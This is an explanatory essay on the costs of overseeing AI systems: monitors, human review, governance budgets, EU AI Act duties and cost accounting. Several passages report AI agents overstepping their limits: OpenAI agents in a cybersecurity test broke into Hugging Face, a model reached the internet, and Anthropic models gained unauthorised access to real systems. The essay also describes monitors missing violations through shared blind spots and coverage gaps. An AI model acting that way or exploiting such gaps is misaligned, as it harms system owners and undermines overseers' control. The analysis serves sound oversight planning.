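More votes did help when OSVerify wasn't allowed to reject any valid proofs. On the research-level problems, raising the number of votes on each alleged error from 10 to 30 increased the share of invalid proofs removed from 38.7% to 56.5%. A firm that can't allow any good work to be stopped therefore needs to pay for more checking than one that can accept a few such mistakes.

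### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Having a model repeat a judgement helps with random slips, but if it misunderstands a step, it will probably misunderstand it every time. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, as had 12 rounds of AI review using leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

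A monitor can also misread cases in the same way as the AI system it checks, especially if the two use the same model or learned from similar data. Suppose the monitor in the example flags 85% of errors in a standard test. In live use, 40% of the errors come from these shared misreadings, and the monitor flags only 20% of those. If it still flags 85% of the rest, it flags 59% of all errors and misses 205 instead of 75. The firm might not notice, because the number of flagged cases would fall only from 3,410 to 3,280.

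Shared blind spots also reduce the value of a second monitor. Suppose the firm adds one with the same price and error rates as the first, and a person reviews any case that either monitor flags. If the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated, the second flags about 64 of the 75 errors that the first missed. It also raises nearly 2,900 new false alarms, so it is worth its cost only if an error costs more than about $420. If it shares most of the first monitor's blind spots and flags only 15 of the missed errors, that threshold rises to about $1,760. The second monitor would score 85% in the standard test in either case.

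To test for shared blind spots, a firm can collect confirmed errors from several AI systems and have the monitor judge all of them. If the monitor misses errors from its own model family more often than equally difficult errors from other families, the blind spots overlap. Testing with planted errors is cheaper, but it can miss the problem if nobody plants the kind that both models misread.

GDPval's automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. But experts also agreed less with each other about better work, so the grader's similarity to the OpenAI models may explain only part of the drop.

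The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one OpenAI model as a monitor for another. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 51% when it also received GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. In this test, giving the monitor more text to read therefore raised the cost of monitoring and led it to catch fewer violations, although other researchers have found cases where a model's reasoning exposed problems that its actions alone didn't.

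AISI warned that models from the same family may fail together, but this result doesn't show that they did. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. Giving the same records to another company's model would test more directly for shared failures. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

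### What AI developers disclose about their own monitoring

AI developers monitor their own agents at a scale few other firms match, and since the summer of 2026 they have published some details. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it aimed to extend reasoning monitoring to every workload that connects a model to tools. Reasoning monitoring means that software reads what a model writes while it works, along with its actions.

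OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, by the company's own figure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, monitoring an AI system that uses five cents of computing per case would cost another cent per case, as in the example above.

The figure covers computing but not the people who respond to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An alert that takes too long to investigate can halt an expensive training run even if nothing was wrong. OpenAI accepts this because the alternative may be another break-in. When it replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring, the first alert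 came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. In a real incident in September, the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside OpenAI's most advanced training, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that alerts are switched off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the hours in which agents can run.

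Coverage is also hard to verify from the outside. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research later tested the system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. The figures cover different periods, but a firm that relied on the first would have greatly overestimated the coverage it was paying for.

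Anthropic has saved on computing by checking some of its traffic only after the fact and using weaker models as monitors. For part of the traffic, it checked a sample of only 0.2% of runs. According to Diario TI, that part included cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring and now requires such tests to be monitored continuously.

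In its largest disclosed commitment of staff, which began in April, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If all 150 engineers had worked on this for three months at the $90 an hour used earlier, their time would have cost about $6.5 million. Only part of that work was monitoring, and the estimate leaves out what the company lost by delaying new features.

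## Fixed costs and the oversight that law requires

Fixed governance costs barely change with the caseload, unlike the costs of review, escalation and monitoring. Laws on human oversight mostly add to fixed costs, because they tend to require suitable designs, documents and competent people rather than a check of every case.

### What it takes to approve a new use

Before a firm puts an AI system to work, somebody has to describe its purpose, work out what could go wrong, test it and decide whether to allow it. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) describes how the payments company Mastercard does this. A core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens proposed uses, concentrating on those that involve personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. The team calls in other specialists when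 a proposal needs them. Anything potentially high-risk goes to a council of senior leaders.

The table shows what a mid-sized firm might spend on one system. The amounts are invented.

| Cost | Amount per year | When the firm has to pay again |
|---|---|---|
| Half of a governance manager's time | $60,000 | Every year |
| Outside audit | $25,000 | Every year |
| Training | $15,000 | When people join or the system changes |
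| Risk assessment and testing | $12,000 | When the model or its use changes |
| Documents and records | $8,000 | When the system or the policy changes |
| **Total** | **$120,000** | |

None of these costs is completely fixed. A firm with more reviewers has more people to train, and a firm with ten AI systems needs more risk assessments than a firm with one.

### From $120 a case to 12 cents

The same $120,000 is prohibitive for a rarely used system but trivial for a busy one. The benefit of good governance also grows with volume. The last column of the next table assumes that good governance lowers the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point and that each error costs $200.

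| Cases per year | Governance cost per case | Losses avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $120 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $12 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $1.20 | $20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.12 | $200,000 |

The firm with 1,000 expense claims a month saved 23 hours a month after review. At $36 an hour, that is worth about $9,900 a year, so the firm would lose money if governance cost more than that. To cover governance costs of $120,000 a year, it would need about 145,000 claims a year, 12 times as many as it has. Including software charges and the cost of errors that review misses would raise the number of claims needed.

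A fixed cost matters when a firm decides whether to use a system, but not when it decides whether to review the next case. Once the firm has paid the $120,000, a $6 review is still worthwhile only if it prevents more than $6 of loss.

Volume also affects which kind of oversight is cheapest. The monitor in the earlier example cost about 21 cents a case, including human follow-up, plus $1,440 a month for a developer to maintain it. Full human review cost $6 a case and needed no such maintenance. Below about 3,000 cases a year, full human review is therefore cheaper than the monitor, and it also catches more errors. A small organisation may do best with full human review, even though it would be far too expensive for a large one.

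Small organisations can also share fixed costs. If they buy a system that many others use, the vendor can spread the cost of its testing and audits over all its customers, as Ramp does with the outside audit that covers its expense reviewer. A firm can also write one risk assessment for several similar uses. But if a system would handle only 50 cases a year, doing them by hand is often cheaper than governing the system properly.

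Large organisations can afford to make governance more efficient. Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, found no commercial tool that met its needs, so it built its own to record the risks of each AI project and the measures taken against them. Fuelle and Sentinella explain that the consultancy uses the process for both internal and client projects, often enough to justify the investment. A firm with three projects a year would do better to keep these records in a spreadsheet.

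### How many people and how long approval takes

Fuelle and Sentinella rely mainly on a spring 2024 survey by IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories responded, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. Credo AI, which sells governance software, produced the report jointly with IAPP.

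On average, respondents expected their organisation to need 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year, and 78% gave a number between one and ten. These figures are hard to turn into costs because many of these people also have other jobs. At $90 an hour, 9.8 full-time employees would cost about $1.8 million a year, but the same people would cost about $180,000 if each spent four hours a week on AI governance. In IAPP's separate survey of privacy governance, 80% of respondents had taken on duties beyond their privacy job, and 68% of those had taken on AI governance. Their employers may have recorded no new cost, even though the added work takes staff time.

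Small organisations are less likely to work on AI governance, which reflects the volume effect. Organisations with less than $100 million in annual revenue made up 20% of the sample, but 39% of those not working on AI governance. Only 12% of respondents whose organisation spent less than $100,000 on AI governance called the budget sufficient, compared with 62% where it spent more than $5 million. Any tendency among people who work in governance to think it deserves more money doesn't explain the difference between these two groups.

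According to Jones (2026), in Credo AI's *The Hidden Tax of Manual AI Governance*, 45% of organisations lose 11 to 20 hours a week to manual governance work, such as reviewing proposed uses and chasing documents. At $90 an hour, that would cost between $51,000 and $94,000 a year. Reviews finish within seven days for 52% of low-risk uses, but take more than a month for 30% of high-risk uses. The article gives no sample size and recommends the kind of software that Credo AI sells.

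Jones argues that the cost of governance grows faster than the use of AI. Among organisations using AI in one or two departments, 5% spent more than 20 hours a week on governance, compared with 23% of those using it more widely. But these figures don't show how much time each approval takes. A firm that has ten times as many uses of AI and spends three times as many hours on governance is spending much less time on each approval.

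Waiting for approval also loses the time a system would have saved. A month's delay would lose the expense team 23 hours. If a system would save 2,000 hours a month, a firm might reasonably hire another assessor to shorten the delay. Jones warns that when approval is slow, teams start to work around it. A firm that counts only the hours spent on formal reviews would then record less time spent on governance while losing track of which systems people were using.

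### What the EU AI Act requires

In Europe, some of this spending will be compulsory. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. It divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use it.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint it in full. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

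- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, overrule or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*).

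Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants could have recruiters review all or only some of the rankings, as long as it could show that the amount of review was adequate for the risk. Other laws may still require a person to take part in a particular decision.

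The main exception concerns systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on such an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. If each check took five minutes at $36 an hour, the two would cost $6 per identification, and the deployer couldn't save money by checking only a sample. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider two checks disproportionate.

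Complying with Article 26 costs more than it seems to, because the person a firm names to oversee the system needs training, the power to overrule it and time to look at it. Time is usually the most expensive of these. IAPP, in an article on small deployers, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A deployer that gives one employee responsibility for 10,000 cases a month has nominally met the requirement, but she could spend only about a minute on each case even if she did nothing else.

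These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

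The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance a "heavier than expected" burden. It also no longer requires firms to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their understanding, partly because the stricter duty was hard on smaller firms. Firms that prepared for the original date have already paid some of the cost, while those that waited have at least another sixteen months to comply.

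Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. A large developer can spread the cost of an audit over billions of uses of its models, so the cost per use should be tiny. But an audit of the developer can't show whether a hospital's staff notice the model's mistakes.

### What officials thought it would cost

The most detailed official estimate predates the Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated the cost of the planned rules. They based their figures on an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, and valued most staff time at €32 an hour.

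The researchers put human oversight at €7,764 a year for each system. Of this, €6,400 pays for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time, €500 for extra software and €864 for 27 hours of other work, including training. They said they didn't know how many systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept, or whether firms would have to redesign their systems.

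The €7,764 estimate does not include the cost of having people review individual cases, which is consistent with an Act that seldom requires such review. At €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours, enough to check 1,200 cases at ten minutes each. Checking 10,000 cases would take about 1,670 hours and cost about €53,000, nearly seven times the whole estimate.

The total for all five groups of requirements, which also cover training data, documents, information for users, and accuracy and robustness, came to €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the system's development cost. Allowing for work that firms would have done anyway lowered this to €18,629 by 2025. Certification by an outside body, if required, would add about €23,000, or €16,800 for a product that already needed certification for other reasons.

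These averages don't show how the cost per employer falls as more employers use the same system. A provider that sells its system to 500 employers could spread the €29,277 across them, at about €59 each. An employer that built the same system for itself would bear the whole cost. If a simple tool cost only €20,000 to develop but needed the same compliance work, complying for one year would cost more than building it.

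The wage of €32 an hour is also doubtful, because most experts at the study's workshop said it was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, human oversight would cost about €15,000 a year instead of €7,764.

Estimates for the whole economy depend much more on how many systems count as high-risk. Renda and colleagues assumed 10% and acknowledged that nobody knew the real share. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's assessment to produce a far higher figure.

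| Estimate | Cost to the EU in 2025 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, high-risk systems only | €0.35–0.73 billion | 10% of AI systems are high-risk |
| Renda and colleagues, all AI systems | €3.5–7.3 billion | Every AI system has to comply |
| Center for Data Innovation | €10.9 billion | Over a third of the non-financial economy is in high-risk sectors |

The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures a firm uses to show that it follows the rules. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, included the cost of setting one up, which he put at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such systems. The Commission is probably right about large medical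 device makers, but a start-up without such a system would have to pay for one.

CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's study, pointed out that the widely reported figures came from its own work. The think tank's total is higher than even the study's upper estimate for all AI systems in Europe, so it should not be read as the likely cost of regulating only high-risk systems. However, the study measured only compliance costs. An evidence paper for the UK government notes that this leaves out wider effects, such as an especially heavy burden on small firms, higher prices for consumers and changes in public trust.

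The European Commission expected the Omnibus's extra relief for smaller companies, including simpler technical documents, to save at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reports. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the projected savings an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation" and doubted that many of the changes would simplify anything.

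The estimates are also hard to reconcile. A saving of €225 million would be between a third and two-thirds of the 2021 study's estimate of what high-risk compliance would cost the whole EU economy in 2025. Either the Commission now expects many more high-risk systems, or it expects compliance to cost far more per system than the study estimated.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so these forecasts can't be compared with actual costs. The closest comparison is the hours organisations report for governance in general. Renda and colleagues' figures imply about 740 hours of staff time a year for one high-risk system. In Credo AI's survey, the most common answer for all of an organisation's manual governance work was 11 to 20 hours a week, or between 570 and 1,040 hours a year. The official estimate could therefore be too high, but the survey covers mainly reviews and approvals, and most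 of the uses organisations approve carry little risk.

### Do oversight duties protect anyone?

Lawmakers require oversight largely because a firm that bears only part of the harm from its errors will check too little. That argument assumes that checkers can find the errors. Ben Green disputed this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably.

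Green argues that a policy requiring human oversight can be worse than no policy. It reassures officials and the public, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

A benefits agency might refuse to let a system with a 10% error rate decide alone, but buy it because officials will check every decision. In 10,000 cases, the system would make about 1,000 errors. If officials catch 90% of them, as the agency expects, 100 people get the wrong decision. If they catch only 40%, as people did with silent errors in the coding experiment, 600 do. The agency pays for 10,000 reviews in either case.

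Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit this evidence for public review and approval. Much of the cost would then come before the system handled its first case, and some systems would never be used.

Defenders of oversight duties usually accept that reviewers miss errors, but answer that oversight has other purposes. A named official with the power to overrule a system gives the person affected somebody to appeal to, and makes it harder for an organisation to claim that nobody was responsible. In a 2023 article on the AI Act and "institutionalised distrust", the legal scholar Johann Laux starts from the same evidence as Green but concludes that the institutions around human overseers should be designed on the assumption that the overseers will sometimes fail.

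The AI Act also goes further than the crudest rules that Green criticises. It requires oversight in addition to setting requirements on accuracy, robustness and data, and it mentions automation bias. But reviewers who are warned that they may trust a system too much won't necessarily catch more of its errors. Green's objection seems right for any rule that an organisation can satisfy by naming a reviewer, but much weaker where the organisation has to show that the reviewer makes a difference.

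How regulators test compliance will therefore matter a great deal. Langer and colleagues compare checklists with empirical tests. A checklist records whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. It is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its reviewers miss most errors. In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a while, and the tester measures whether they notice wrong outputs and overrule them correctly. This shows whether oversight works, but it requires experts in human behaviour and may have to be repeated when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people only when a checklist gives an unclear result.

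The official estimate allows little time for such tests. Renda and colleagues gave the outside body six hours to assess human oversight, two for reading documents and four for testing. A test that measures the detection rate by planting 50 errors among 500 cases would take about 83 hours of reviewing at ten minutes a case. At €32 an hour, the reviewing would cost about €2,700, and designing the test and interpreting the results would add to that. A bank with a million credit applications a year could easily afford this, but for a lender with 300 it would add at least €9 to the cost of each decision.

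A provider could run the test once and share the results with its customers, which would spread the cost. But Langer and colleagues warn that results from one setting may not carry over to another. Oversight that works for trained staff at a large bank could fail at a small lender where one employee does it between other tasks.

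## How organisations record oversight costs

Few accounting systems contain the figures a firm needs to decide how much review is worth paying for. The AI vendor bills the firm every month, but the 20 minutes an accountant spends checking the AI's work don't appear as a separate expense, because her salary already covers them.

### Why review is missing from the accounts

People do much of the reviewing as part of other jobs. A developer who spends a third of her week reading an agent's code is still listed on the payroll as a developer, and if she fills in a timesheet, she probably records the whole week as software development.

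The costs also fall into different budgets. In a typical firm, IT pays for the software, finance employs the people who check the invoices, and compliance commissions the audit. EY describes AI costs as split across vendors and functions, with risk and compliance teams handling governance separately, so each manager sees only part of the total. IDC (2026), a market research firm, writes that most enterprises can't say with confidence who is responsible for even the vendor's bill. Splunk's *What is Agent Tokenomics?* adds that charges for automated validation, security checks and evaluation are often not visible in that bill, so firms never budget for them deliberately.

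Savings get more attention than oversight costs because whoever proposes an AI project usually has to estimate the savings to get it approved, while nobody has the same reason to estimate the cost of review. Rotascale's *The Agent Watchtower, Part 4*, a vendor's blog post, lists the monthly costs of running agents that handle a million interactions. The list omits human review, and the post concludes that model charges make up 70–80% of the total. Later, the post describes people reviewing 1% of a million decisions at $5 each, which accounts for $50,000 of the $54,485 total, or 92%. Rotascale gives no source for its prices, but even at $1 each, the reviews would account for more than two-thirds of the cost.

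### A ledger for 1,000 invoices

*Your AI Saved Time. Did It Create Value?* (2026), an article by the American accounting firm MGO, uses the example of a hypothetical team that processes 1,000 invoices a month. A machine-learning model flags invoices that may need special handling. Employees still post the invoices and authorise the payments.

| | Hours per month |
|---|---|
| Screening before AI | 160 |
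| Screening with AI | 60 |
| **Gross time saved** | **100** |
| Added review | 30 |
| Added correction | 10 |
| **Net time saved** | **60** |
| Used for documented follow-up with vendors | 40 |
| No recorded use | 20 |

The team's payroll and overtime spending stay the same, so it has saved no money. Its backlog falls from 500 items to 350, but the team changed other procedures at the same time, so it can't attribute the whole improvement to AI.

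Claims about time released, time used and money saved need different evidence. The team needs comparable records of effort before and after to claim that it released 60 hours. It needs to name the work and the person responsible for it to claim that it used 40 of them. A claim of money saved needs a documented fall in spending, or a cost the firm had credible plans to incur and then avoided. Released time is hard to turn into money because 60 hours is only three-eighths of a full-time post. The firm saves cash if it cuts overtime, ends a temporary contract or leaves a vacancy unfilled.

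If staff time costs $36 an hour and the software costs $1,500 a month, whether the pilot pays for itself depends on which costs and savings the firm counts.

| What the firm counts | Hours | Value | After paying for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross time saved | 100 | $3,600 | +$2,100 |
| Net time saved | 60 | $2,160 | +$660 |
| Time put to documented use | 40 | $1,440 | −$60 |
| Money saved | 0 | $0 | −$1,500 |

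A firm that mainly wanted better follow-up with vendors might gladly pay $60 for it, and MGO accepts that higher costs can be worthwhile if service improves. But many firms would approve the project based on the first row alone, without working out the others.

Even this ledger is incomplete. Nobody has tested whether the model misses invoices that need attention, so the cost of missed errors is unknown. MGO's list of full costs also includes licences, usage, integration, repeated attempts, monitoring and recovery. MGO recommends separating one-off costs from recurring ones and keeping unknown costs visible, so that they aren't counted as zero.

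### The price of a minute

A firm can estimate what review costs without asking everybody to keep a timesheet. Kaplan and Anderson's *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing* describes a method for assigning a department's costs to the work it does. The firm estimates what a minute of the department's capacity costs and how many minutes each activity takes, then multiplies the two to get the cost of the activity.

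The older version of activity-based costing asked employees how they divided their time. According to Martin, an emeritus accounting professor who summarised the method, people tend to assign all their hours to activities and leave out idle time, which overstates the cost of every activity. The newer version starts from practical capacity, which managers can estimate as 80–85% of paid hours.

Take three reviewers who each work 160 hours a month and cost $36 an hour, or $17,280 in all. At 80%, their practical capacity is 23,040 minutes, so a minute costs 75 cents. Cases differ, which Kaplan and Anderson handle with a "time equation". For these reviewers it might be

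minutes per case = 3 + 5 (if she has to read the agent's log) + 8 (if she has to correct the output)

A simple case then costs $2.25, and a case that needs both the log and a correction costs $12. Suppose the team reviews 4,000 cases in a month, of which 1,000 need the log and 300 need correcting.

| | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic review of 4,000 cases | 12,000 | $9,000 |
| Reading the log in 1,000 cases | 5,000 | $3,750 |
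| Correcting 300 outputs | 2,400 | $1,800 |
| Unused capacity | 3,640 | $2,730 |
| **Total** | **23,040** | **$17,280** |

The average case costs $3.64. Dividing all the reviewers' paid time among the cases would have given $4.32, about 19% more. In the table, reading logs costs twice as much as correcting outputs, so a better handover could save more than a more accurate model.

Unused capacity isn't necessarily waste, since a team that answers escalated cases needs some of it to keep the queue short.

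The method works just as well for review that people do inside other jobs. If a firm knows that engineers reviewed 500 changes at 20 minutes each, and that a minute of an engineer's time costs $1.90, it can put the cost of that review at $19,000 without changing anyone's job title. The time per review is the weak point in this calculation. Developers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI made them faster, so managers' guesses about review time deserve little trust. Software can record when a reviewer opens a case and when she decides it, but the recorded time includes any breaks she takes while the case is open. Firms can check their estimates by timing a sample of reviews directly, or by comparing the total estimated minutes with the hours staff actually had available.

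### Does more review reduce failures?

Knowing what review costs doesn't show whether it achieves anything. Manufacturers have long used a method for this called cost-of-quality accounting. ASQ's *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, from the American Society for Quality, defines it as a way to find out how much of an organisation's resources go into preventing poor quality, appraising quality and dealing with failures. Basu (2023), in *Quality and Operational Excellence*, credits Feigenbaum with setting out the four categories in 1956. They fit AI work easily:

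- Prevention covers work that stops errors from happening, such as rewriting an unclear policy, testing the system before use and training staff.
- Appraisal covers looking for errors, through human review, monitoring and random samples.
- Internal failure is the cost of correcting errors that somebody catches before the output takes effect.
- External failure is the cost of escaped errors, including the correction.

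In MGO's ledger, the 30 hours of review are appraisal and the 10 hours of correction are internal failure. External failure is blank.

The next table uses the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 200 errors, in which each review costs $6, reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the cases they review, and each escaped error costs $200. It adds a cost of $20 for each correction and $2,000 for prevention. In the last row, the firm spends another $5,000 to rewrite unclear rules, which halves the number of errors.

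| | Prevention | Appraisal | Internal failure | External failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the riskiest 1,000 cases | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,680 | $25,520 | $35,200 |
| Review every case | $2,000 | $60,000 | $2,800 | $13,200 | $78,000 |
| Review the riskiest 1,000 and rewrite the rules | $7,000 | $6,000 | $840 | $12,760 | $26,600 |

Reviewing every case costs another $54,000 and cuts external failure costs by about $12,300, while rewriting the rules costs $5,000 and cuts them by slightly more. A firm that recorded all its oversight costs under one heading would see spending rise in both cases but couldn't tell which change worked.

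A firm can track the categories from month to month, even though it won't have the three rows side by side. If appraisal costs rise and external failure costs stay the same, the extra review is probably catching very little. A fall in internal failure costs is harder to interpret, because either the AI is making fewer errors or reviewers are catching fewer of them. External failure costs eventually show which is happening, since they fall if the AI is making fewer errors and rise if reviewers are missing more.

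Customers can take several months to discover mistakes, so a firm should record each loss against the month in which the wrong output took effect. If it uses the month of the complaint instead, careless reviewing in January will look like careless reviewing in April.

### Six measures and how they mislead

Costs come late and in large, irregular amounts, so organisations also need measures they can track weekly. These six measures cover most of what a firm needs to know about its review process.

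| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review minutes per case | Minutes spent reviewing / cases reviewed | Falls when reviewers skim, or when easier cases reach them |
| Escalation rate | Cases passed to a person / all cases | Falls when somebody raises the threshold, even if the AI is no better |
| Override rate | Outputs that reviewers reject or change / outputs reviewed | Is low when outputs are good and when reviewers aren't paying attention |
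| Detection rate on planted errors | Planted errors caught / planted errors shown | Is too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Escaped errors found later | Errors found after taking effect / outputs that took effect | Falls when nobody looks for errors |
| Full cost per accepted output | (AI charges + oversight cost + losses from escaped errors) / outputs accepted | Falls when reviewers accept bad work, until the losses appear |

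The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is probably the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread. If an AI system gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, they override 1.4% of outputs. If the rate then drops to 0.7%, the AI may have halved its errors, or the reviewers may now be catching only 35% of them. Organisations can find out which by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. That share stays at 70% if the AI improved and falls to 35% if the reviewers got worse. Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to pay attention. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be rejecting good outputs.

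The average review time per case can fall while total review time rises. If a team reviews 1,000 cases in one month at four minutes each, and 2,000 the next month at three minutes each, the average falls by a quarter but the total hours rise by half. The average also doesn't show the occasional case that takes an hour, so the firm should look at the spread too.

Errors that escape review are hard to count because the people who discover them may have no reason to report them. A customer who receives $50 too much, for example, may not complain, though one who receives too little probably will. To estimate how many errors escape, a firm needs someone who didn't approve the outputs to check a random sample of those that have already taken effect.

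Full cost per accepted output combines all the costs in one figure, but it can make bad reviewing look good for a while. For example, suppose the firm that reviews its riskiest 1,000 cases also pays AI charges of five cents a case, and counts an output as accepted if it uses it unchanged.

| | Careful reviewers, catching 70% | Careless reviewers, catching nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 9,916 | 10,000 |
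| Cost per accepted output before any complaints | $1.03 | $0.85 |
| Cost per accepted output once all losses are known | $3.60 | $5.25 |

For the first few months, the careless team looks 17% cheaper. A manager who earns a bonus for reducing this figure could have changed jobs before the losses appear.

Collecting the measures also takes time. If reviewers spend a minute writing down the reason for each decision, 4,000 cases a month add about 67 hours of work. Software can count escalations and overrides with almost no extra work, and the firm can ask for written reasons only for overrides and a small sample of approvals.

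### Dividing shared costs between departments

When several departments use the same AI system, somebody has to decide who pays for its oversight. Rotascale proposes this formula:

department's cost = direct costs + (shared platform costs × its share of usage) + (governance costs × its share of risk)

Direct costs include a department's model charges and the time people spend on its escalated cases. Platform costs include monitoring records and the software that enforces rules. Governance costs cover the review team, audits, policy work and incident response.

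Suppose customer service accounts for 90% of usage and recruitment for 10%, but the firm attributes 60% of the risk to recruitment, where a biased decision could lead to a lawsuit. The platform costs $4,000 a month and governance $10,000.

| | Customer service | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $9,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of platform | $3,600 | $400 |
| Share of governance, by risk | $4,000 | $6,000 |
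| **Total** | **$16,600** | **$8,400** |
| Total if the firm divided governance by usage | $21,600 | $3,400 |

If an organisation divided governance costs by usage, customer service would pay for most of the governance work that recruitment causes, and recruitment would look cheap to automate. Dividing the costs by risk seems fairer, but nobody can measure each department's share of the risk the way they can measure usage, and every department has a reason to argue that its own share is small.

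Charging for escalations can also backfire. A department that pays for each escalated case can cut its bill by raising the threshold for escalation, and the errors this lets through may cost somebody else money. If the department also has to pay for those errors, it has much less to gain from raising the threshold.

The FinOps Foundation is an industry body for people who manage technology spending. Its *FinOps for AI Overview* advises firms to show teams their costs before charging them, because seeing the figures is often enough to change behaviour.

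Model charges are difficult to divide between departments because vendors don't itemise their invoices that way. FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* sets out three steps. The firm first gives each team and application its own key, the code a program uses to access a model. It then uses whatever breakdown the vendor offers. If that isn't enough, it routes requests through software that labels each one with the user, application and department. A firm could put the same labels on the items in its review queue, then add up the model charges and review minutes for each use.

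### What the new cost standards count

In recent guidance, the FinOps Foundation says that databases, monitoring records and other surrounding infrastructure, which the vendor's invoice leaves out, often make up 40–60% of an AI feature's cost. It also recommends tracking the cost per successful outcome, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that meet the firm's quality standard. In its example, runs costing $1,200 produce 8,000 good results, so each good result costs 15 cents.

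That figure excludes the cost of human time. If a person paid $36 an hour spent two minutes checking each of 10,000 runs, the review would cost $12,000 and raise the cost of each good result to $1.65, eleven times the original figure. The overview mentions "platform labor" as a broader cost, but none of the 12 measures it lists covers review minutes, escalations or overrides.

Fuller (2026), in *FinOps and Tokenomics*, explains this as a division of labour. FinOps focuses on what a firm was charged and who is responsible for the charge. Tokenomics, a newer discipline named after the tokens by which AI companies charge, covers everything from electricity to people. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, launched a Tokenomics Foundation in August to develop standards for the discipline, including a model of the full cost of AI. The announcement mentions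 human labour "in the form of engineers" but not the people who check the outputs, though such a model could include them.

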